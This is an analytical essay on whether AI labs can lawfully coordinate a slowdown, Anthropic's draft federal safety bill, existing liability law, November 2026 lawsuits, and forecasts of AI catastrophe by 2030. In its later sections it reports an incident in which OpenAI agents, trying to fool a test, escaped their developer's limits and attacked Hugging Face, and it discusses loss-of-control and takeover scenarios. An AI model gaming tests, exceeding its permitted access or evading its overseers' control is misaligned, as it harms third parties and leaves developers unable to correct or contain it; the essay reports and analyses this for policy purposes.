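Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because rivals would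 be agreeing not to develop or release products.

This hypothetical example shows why the law is so strict. Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on improving their models, because whichever stopped would lose its customers to the other. If they agree to spend only $5 billion each, neither loses customers and each saves $5 billion, but their subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Even if the companies acted purely for safety, their subscribers are no better off than if they had done it for the money. Amodei meant to reassure readers when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," but that is close to what worries antitrust lawyers.

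Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in scale.

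The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a formal pact, a court might well treat it as automatically illegal. A middle version, in which each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

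Amodei's plan has the same difficulty. A slowdown works better if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow verification and punish cheating, but all of these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Anthropic could accept embedded evaluators on its own without much antitrust risk, but a pact that relied on those evaluators to enforce a joint speed limit would be far riskier.

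Huang is therefore right about the kind of slowdown he accepts, because a company can hold back alone without a new antitrust law. But Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint slowdown under current law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Both lawyers could be right, since sharing information about safety tests restricts competition much less than agreeing on how fast to improve.

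### Did anyone ask for an exemption?

Amodei openly asked for an exception to existing laws. His September essay called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging." *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

Earlier in 2026, before the essay was published, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had not enacted any such exemption by the time of the CBS interview. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That goes well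 beyond a waiver for certain conversations. A narrow waiver might let rivals discuss a dangerous flaw they had all found, while a broad one could let them agree on how quickly to release products.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

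On September 18, the day CBS released the first parts of Huang's interview, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) noted the possible harm to people who pay for subscriptions. Stan found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint, which consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

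The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on something. A public proposal and several friendly replies may not be enough, and the statement of principles they signed at the White House on September 29 set no limit on speed. But even a weak case can take years and cost a lot to defend. Anyone planning a joint slowdown would have good reason to want legal protection first, so "completely unnecessary" is too strong.

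Antitrust officials were wary of granting an exemption. On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said such companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the exemption bid "a ruse." Another senior American official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

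Many specialists would prefer official guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow AI development for safety needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But several favored guidance from the antitrust agencies. Two mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would help, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue.

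Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross certain danger thresholds. A company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear without an exemption. Such a law would add to AI companies' legal obligations. Felstead considers it unlikely in the near term, and Huang's "no new laws" position would rule it out.

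### What new duties did Anthropic ask for?

In June, three months before the CBS interview, Amodei proposed mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes him as saying that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed." He considered existing transparency laws insufficient. Axios thought the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In September, Amodei also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at Anthropic's competitors.

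Ferguson's complaint therefore fits the facts better than Huang's, because Ferguson objected to the companies asking for both regulation and an exemption. Huang mentioned only the exemption, which makes it look as if the companies only want fewer rules.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would create new federal duties by requiring independent evaluators to examine frontier developers and their models and to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

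But the power to block a model was much weaker than Amodei's June essay suggested. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

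In June, Amodei wanted models to meet a safety standard. Under the draft, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. This difference matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, as is likely with a new kind of model. The Hugging Face incident would not have met the damage threshold by itself, because it caused little economic harm. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that the same model could soon do something far worse.

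Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

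The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and here Huang's claim has its best support. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws:

| State law | In effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
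| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 |

Unlike lawsuits alone, these laws require companies to disclose their plans and admit auditors even if no one has been harmed. But none of the duties in the table requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The fines can also be small relative to revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the state's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The reporting duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

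California's law was already in force when Huang spoke. A company that asks Congress to override it is asking for relief from an existing law, although Anthropic proposed federal rules in its place. FRONTIER would override much the same state laws, and an earlier draft limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft went further in one respect, since it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

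Huang is poorly placed to object to this, because he and Anthropic both want relief from having to follow different rules in every state. In December 2025 he criticized the growing patchwork of state AI laws and warned that 50 sets of rules would bring the industry to a halt, as reported in Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. He and Anthropic disagree about whether Congress should replace the state laws with federal ones.

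After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he said he had not read the text, which his team had written after requests from some congressional offices, and that the team had gone beyond its intended task. This makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei himself wants, though his company was still showing it to lawmakers.

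### How much of Huang's claim survives?

Huang was right that at least one company calling for caution wanted relief from some existing laws. Anthropic asked for relief from antitrust law for a limited purpose, and a month after the interview the public learned that it also wanted Congress to override state safety laws. But Huang was wrong to say that such companies wanted this rather than more regulation. Anthropic had publicly asked for mandatory testing, outside evaluators and a government power to block models, and even its weak draft bill contained duties that federal law does not impose.

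The suggestion that the "doomsday narrative" is a way to get this relief is harder to support. Amodei announced the legal problem himself and gave plaintiffs their evidence, which is odd if Anthropic mainly wanted freedom from antitrust law. The draft bill gives skeptics a better argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable, since the company had been in a dispute with the Trump administration, but it still reflects a commercial interest and seems to have weakened Anthropic's safety proposal.

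### Can existing law and market forces do the job?

More broadly, Huang says the country needs no new AI laws because current law and market forces can manage the risks. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that the AI developer Cohere also objected to Anthropic's call for joint safety standards.

Existing law covers a lot. Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. This could help a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty medical AI, although courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Product liability usually does not cover purely financial losses. It is also a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for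 negligence instead and prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

Someone also has to be willing to sue. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, so Huang's company may be the one deciding whether to sue OpenAI, one of its most important customers.

Criminal law works best against people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Someone who orders an agent to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime, just as if they had done it themselves. Accidents are harder to prosecute, because hacking laws generally require intent. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, and prosecutors can't charge the agents.

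Consumer protection law is more flexible. It forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and a state attorney general can enforce it without waiting for an injured customer to come forward. If a company says its model is safer than its tests show, this is the obvious law to use. It is less clear how the law applies to a company that openly admits its models might be dangerous.

The best argument for Huang's position is that existing law may be enough for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice, while new safety rules can delay useful products because of dangers that never appear. Existing law can influence companies before any harm occurs, because they want to avoid paying damages and their executives want to avoid prison. If harm does occur, courts can compensate the victims, and other companies learn from the case.

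The threat of damages deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the scale Amodei feared from a swarm of agents. The expected damage is $5 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. Requiring insurance would reduce the gap, but that would be a new law. The threat of damages is useless against the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

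Courts can also order a company to stop before it does harm. But a judge normally wants strong evidence that serious injury is likely, and such evidence is hard to provide for something that has never happened.

### The November lawsuits

Two lawsuits in November 2026 will test how far existing law reaches. In one, California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Huang recommended this kind of accountability, and the case involves a real victim and an event that investigators have described in detail. The suit also came four months after the break-in. If California wins, other labs will have a strong reason to isolate their tests properly, and Huang will be able to say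 that they learned to do so without a new federal law.

In the other suit, nonprofits are trying to use existing law before a catastrophe happens. Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

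Those warnings could prove expensive for the people who gave them, because a chief executive who has publicly said that AI agents might escape control will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. This is another reason to doubt that the warnings are only marketing, since a company's lawyers would much prefer that its executives say nothing. Anthropic now faces two lawsuits, one over an alleged agreement to slow down and one over its refusal to stop.

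The nonprofits will probably find it much harder to win than California. They are asking a judge to halt work at five companies because of harm that has not happened, under laws that courts mostly apply to ordinary business misconduct. The companies can reply that the leaders who warn of the danger also say it can be managed. If the judge rules that the court cannot act until the harm is closer or more certain, that would support Amodei's case for giving the government new powers. If the nonprofits win, Huang would be right that existing law is strong enough to deal with dangerous AI, but Nvidia would lose a large part of its business.

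## Can the chance of catastrophe by 2030 be zero?

How much new law AI needs depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Huang's figure on CBS was 0%, but the argument over it mixes up four different claims:

- AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030.
- AI will kill everyone at some point, perhaps much later.
- AI will cause a smaller catastrophe by 2030, such as millions of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
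- People will permanently lose control of AI, whether or not anyone dies.

Huang's 0% covers only extinction by 2030, whereas Amodei's September warning was about a smaller catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also quotes Amodei as putting the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That estimate does not contradict Huang's 0%, because it has no deadline and an event on that scale need not kill everyone.

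A prediction that humanity will survive past a certain date is less reassuring if people could lose control of AI before then. Suppose AI systems took irreversible control of the world's infrastructure in 2029 and humanity died out in 2035. Huang's claim about 2030 would have been correct, but by 2030 it would already have been too late to prevent the extinction. Someone who worries about extinction should therefore care most about when people lose the ability to prevent it.

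### Why the date matters

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within 30 years and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all 30 years is 90%, so the chance of surviving any one year is the 30th root of 0.9, or about 99.65%. The risk is therefore about 0.35% a year and 1.4% over four years. That person can be very worried about AI and still think Huang will almost certainly be right about 2030.

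The risk is probably not the same every year, and the same 10% gives quite different results depending on when the danger arrives:

| How the 10% risk is spread | Risk in the first four years |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 30 years | 1.4% |
| Over 30 years, with the yearly risk doubling every five years | 0.12% |
| Evenly over 10 years | 4.1% |

The bottom row is close to the view of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate. According to 凤凰网, he told the BBC on September 9, 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He considered 10% a reasonable estimate.

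### What would a literal zero mean?

A probability of exactly zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Under Bayes' rule, you update a belief by multiplying its odds by how much more likely the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives extinction by 2030 a chance of 1 in 10,000, and something happens that is 1,000 times as likely if extinction is coming. The chance rises to about 9%. Someone who started at zero would stay there even if AI systems had seized the power grid and begun making a virus, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

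Scoring rules for forecasts show the same problem. One common rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get negative scores. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores −6.9, someone who gave it one in a million scores −13.8, and someone who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. If the disaster doesn't happen, the 0% forecast beats the 0.1% forecast by only 0.001, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by saying "impossible" instead of "very unlikely".

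Other scoring rules are more lenient. The Brier score, which squares the error, never penalizes a forecast by more than 1 and barely distinguishes 0% from 0.1%. And if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. But the logarithmic rule still shows how strong a claim a forecast of exactly 0% is.

### Did Huang mean "negligible"?

Huang probably didn't mean zero literally. In December 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about the fear that people would lose control of AI and no longer be the dominant species. "I just think it's not going to happen," Huang replied, then added, "I just think it's extremely unlikely." TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan* quotes both sentences, although its headline describes doomsday as "never going to happen." Huang seems to use "won't happen" and "extremely unlikely" to mean the same thing, as many people do. His claim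 to Rogan was also broader than the one he made on CBS, because it was about loss of control with no deadline.

Huang was less certain elsewhere in the same conversation. When Rogan asked how much winning the AI race matters to national security, he replied that nobody really knows what AI will do to people's lives or to geopolitics, according to TechSpot. He didn't directly answer when asked about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity. If nobody knows how AI will affect the balance of military power, it is hard to be so confident about the worst case. This doesn't strictly contradict the 0% figure, since someone can be unsure how a technology will turn out and still be sure that one outcome won't happen.

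"Negligible" is also vague. Any chance below 0.5% is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent. With more than 8 billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction means an average of over 32 million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means about 8,000. Huang's figure is consistent with both risks, which a government should treat very differently.

### The case for a very low figure

One good argument for a very low figure is that the deadline was little more than four years away when Huang spoke. Even if someone built a superintelligence in 2028, it would have only about two years to kill everyone, and factories, laboratories and supply chains take time to build or take over.

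Many things would also have to go wrong. Hinton has described how the process might start without any malicious person. An AI pursuing an ordinary goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people," according to the headline of Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. That is still a long way from extinction. For illustration, suppose the chances are as follows, each assuming that everything above it has already happened:

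- Someone builds AI capable of defeating humanity by 2029: 30%.
- That AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival: 20%.
- It escapes human control, and nobody manages to stop it: 20%.
- It kills everyone before the end of 2030: 10%.

Multiplied together, these give 0.12%. If every step has a 10% chance, the result is 0.01%.

This calculation can mislead. At 50% per step the answer is about 6%, and nobody can measure these probabilities. Adding steps also tends to lower the result, because people often forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI capable of defeating humanity would by definition be very hard to stop. But the calculation shows why a person can take each step seriously and still end up with a very small number.

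Killing everyone is especially difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI that already controlled everything it needed would gain little by hunting them down. The organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). Even by that definition, a disaster that killed 99.9% of people would not count, because 8 million would survive.

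Governments would probably also react before a catastrophe happened. The US government showed it can act quickly on June 12, 2026, when it suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Smaller disasters could prompt much stronger measures, but only if they happened early enough and people could still shut the systems down.

Huang also often cites failed predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists. These failures are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it. The absence of smaller AI catastrophes so far is more informative, though today's agents have existed for only a few years.

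Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-term predictions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

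A low figure is also somewhat at odds with Huang's own expectations for AI. He told Rogan that within two or three years AI will probably generate 90% of the world's knowledge. If he is right, far more could change by 2030 than one would usually expect in four years.

### Hinton's 10% to 20%

In the September 23 podcast, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang replied, according to Scribner. Dina reported that he would tell Hinton "it's irresponsible to say all that." Huang also falsely claimed that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton insisted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of the field doubted it, and Nvidia now earns most of its money from them.

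Huang is right that the estimate has no scientific basis, but Hinton had already said so. In an April 2025 interview, he gave a "sort of 10% to 20% chance" that AI will take over and called this a "wild guess," according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He used the same phrase on CNN in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reported that at a July 2025 event he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and called such numbers "just gut feelings."

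It is also unclear which outcome the figure refers to. Hinton spoke in April 2025 of AI taking control. In accounts of the Klein interview, Scribner wrote of "societal collapse" and Dina of "societal destruction", while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, wrote of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. Society could collapse without humanity dying out, and AI could take control without either happening.

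Hinton replied to Huang in an interview that The Guardian published on October 13. According to Constantin, Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he added.

The bus analogy illustrates well that a 10% chance is high when the harm is severe. But it doesn't show that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and people do board buses that have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. A passenger also loses little by refusing to board, whereas giving up advanced AI could mean losing the cures Amodei hopes for.

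Hinton is overconfident too. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but also that it would be silly to put it at only 1%. If nobody can estimate it, he can't rule out 1%. In April 2025 he said the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that, but they don't. Yann LeCun, for instance, puts the risk of doom below 0.01%, according to a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), though even he, one of the field's best-known skeptics, doesn't say it is zero.

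### What do forecasters say?

The newest forecasts with a 2030 deadline come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

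In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' estimates depended on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant, and a 1% chance if AI can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. For 2100, the two figures were 2% and 10%.

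Most other studies asked about extinction with a much later deadline or none at all:

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
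| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 published researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.01% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% |

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of exactly what Huang ruled out, and the superforecasters among them put it at one in a million. But they finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and they badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures that the Forecasting Research Institute later checked, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Their estimate of extinction risk may also be far too low, and if it is a thousand times too low, the right figure is 0.1%.

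None of the 2026 studies in the table asked about extinction by 2030. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, so the panel's median expert would presumably put the chance of extinction by 2030 well below 1% even if AI progresses rapidly, and below 0.08% if it doesn't. On this evidence, Huang's 0% is about right as a rounded estimate of that chance, and is wrong only if it means that extinction is impossible. However, half of the experts gave answers above the median, and some may have been much higher.

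AI researchers in the table's largest survey estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because some researchers gave very high answers. When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. Neither version is much help in estimating the risk by 2030, but both make it hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as the view of only a few companies with products to sell.

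Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% to a similar question, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on AI's existential risks are probably more worried than average. Similarly, according to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, people who think advanced AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The leaders' median date for an even chance of AI that matches human abilities generally was 2033, so much of the 25% chance they gave presumably falls after 2030.

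Even careful discussion may not resolve disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. A good forecasting record can't settle who is right either, because the people who predicted short-term events best in the 2022 tournament were about as worried about long-term risks as the others.

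Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The 2026 panel also considered an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 16% to 18% by 2031. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Amodei's botnet would easily meet the $100 billion threshold.

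Some national security professionals also worry about permanent loss of control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) introduced a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers. According to the think tank's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within 10 years, with no way to regain control, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people. The sample is small, but the respondents don't sell AI models or chips.

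### If no number is scientific, what about zero?

Huang's best objection to these forecasts is that they aren't science. Answers can depend so heavily on how a question is worded that the method doesn't measure risk very well. In surveys of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to about 1 in 15 million, when the researchers changed the wording.

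Estimates of the chance of "doom" are also hard to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that the word can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe, and that nobody has access to an objective probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) says the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how people saw AI's progress toward human-level intelligence, so surveys only a few years old may no longer be valid.

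Critics can also cite *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), in which researchers put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from text in which people often mention 10%, so their agreement is not independent confirmation and may mostly show how common that figure has become.

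But these objections also apply to zero, since it is the most confident probability possible. Someone who thinks science cannot supply a number should say the chance is unknown, which is close to what Huang told Rogan about AI's effects in general.

Huang could reply that the burden of proof is on the people who predict disaster, since nobody can calculate the odds of every imaginary danger before ignoring it. That rule is sensible when there is no reason to fear something. It is less convincing here, because OpenAI's agents have already violated their developer's limits, and Marks said there is no robust method for preventing such behavior. Even where the rule applies, it is only a guide to how to act and doesn't show that the chance of disaster is zero.

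Forecasts can still be useful if people don't treat them as measurements. A forecaster has to say which outcome they mean and by when, details that the public argument about Huang's remark left out. The difference between 4% and 5% is meaningless, but people who say 0.0001% and people who say 10% really do disagree, and policies that make sense at 10% would be absurd at 0.0001%, and vice versa.

### What did the events of 2026 show?

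The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence about loss of control than about extinction, because OpenAI temporarily lost control of hundreds of agents. Hinton told The Guardian that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ..."

The agents in the incident were trying to fool a test, not to hurt anyone, and there is no evidence that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, let alone controlled factories or made weapons. In the illustrative calculation above, the incident mainly affects two numbers: the chance that a powerful AI would pursue a harmful goal and the chance that it would escape control. If the incident doubled one of them from 20% to 40%, the chance of extinction by 2030 would also double, from 0.12% to 0.24%, but would still be small.

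The incident might reasonably raise estimates of smaller catastrophes more. The expert panel and the national security survey both finished before it became public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the national security report's lead author, was sure that recent losses of control would have influenced the results.

Besides the mathematics olympiad, AI models also beat expectations on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and understanding long texts. These results suggest that powerful AI could arrive sooner than most forecasters expected, which makes a short deadline less reassuring than it was in 2022. But a mathematics test measures whether a model can solve hard problems, not whether it would turn against people or could keep power stations running with no people left.

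Constantin reported that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails. Researchers would have better evidence if developers reported every failure and how many tests they ran. They could then calculate how often agents escape and whether escapes are becoming more common, but they would still be guessing about the later steps towards catastrophe, which matter most to the chance of extinction.
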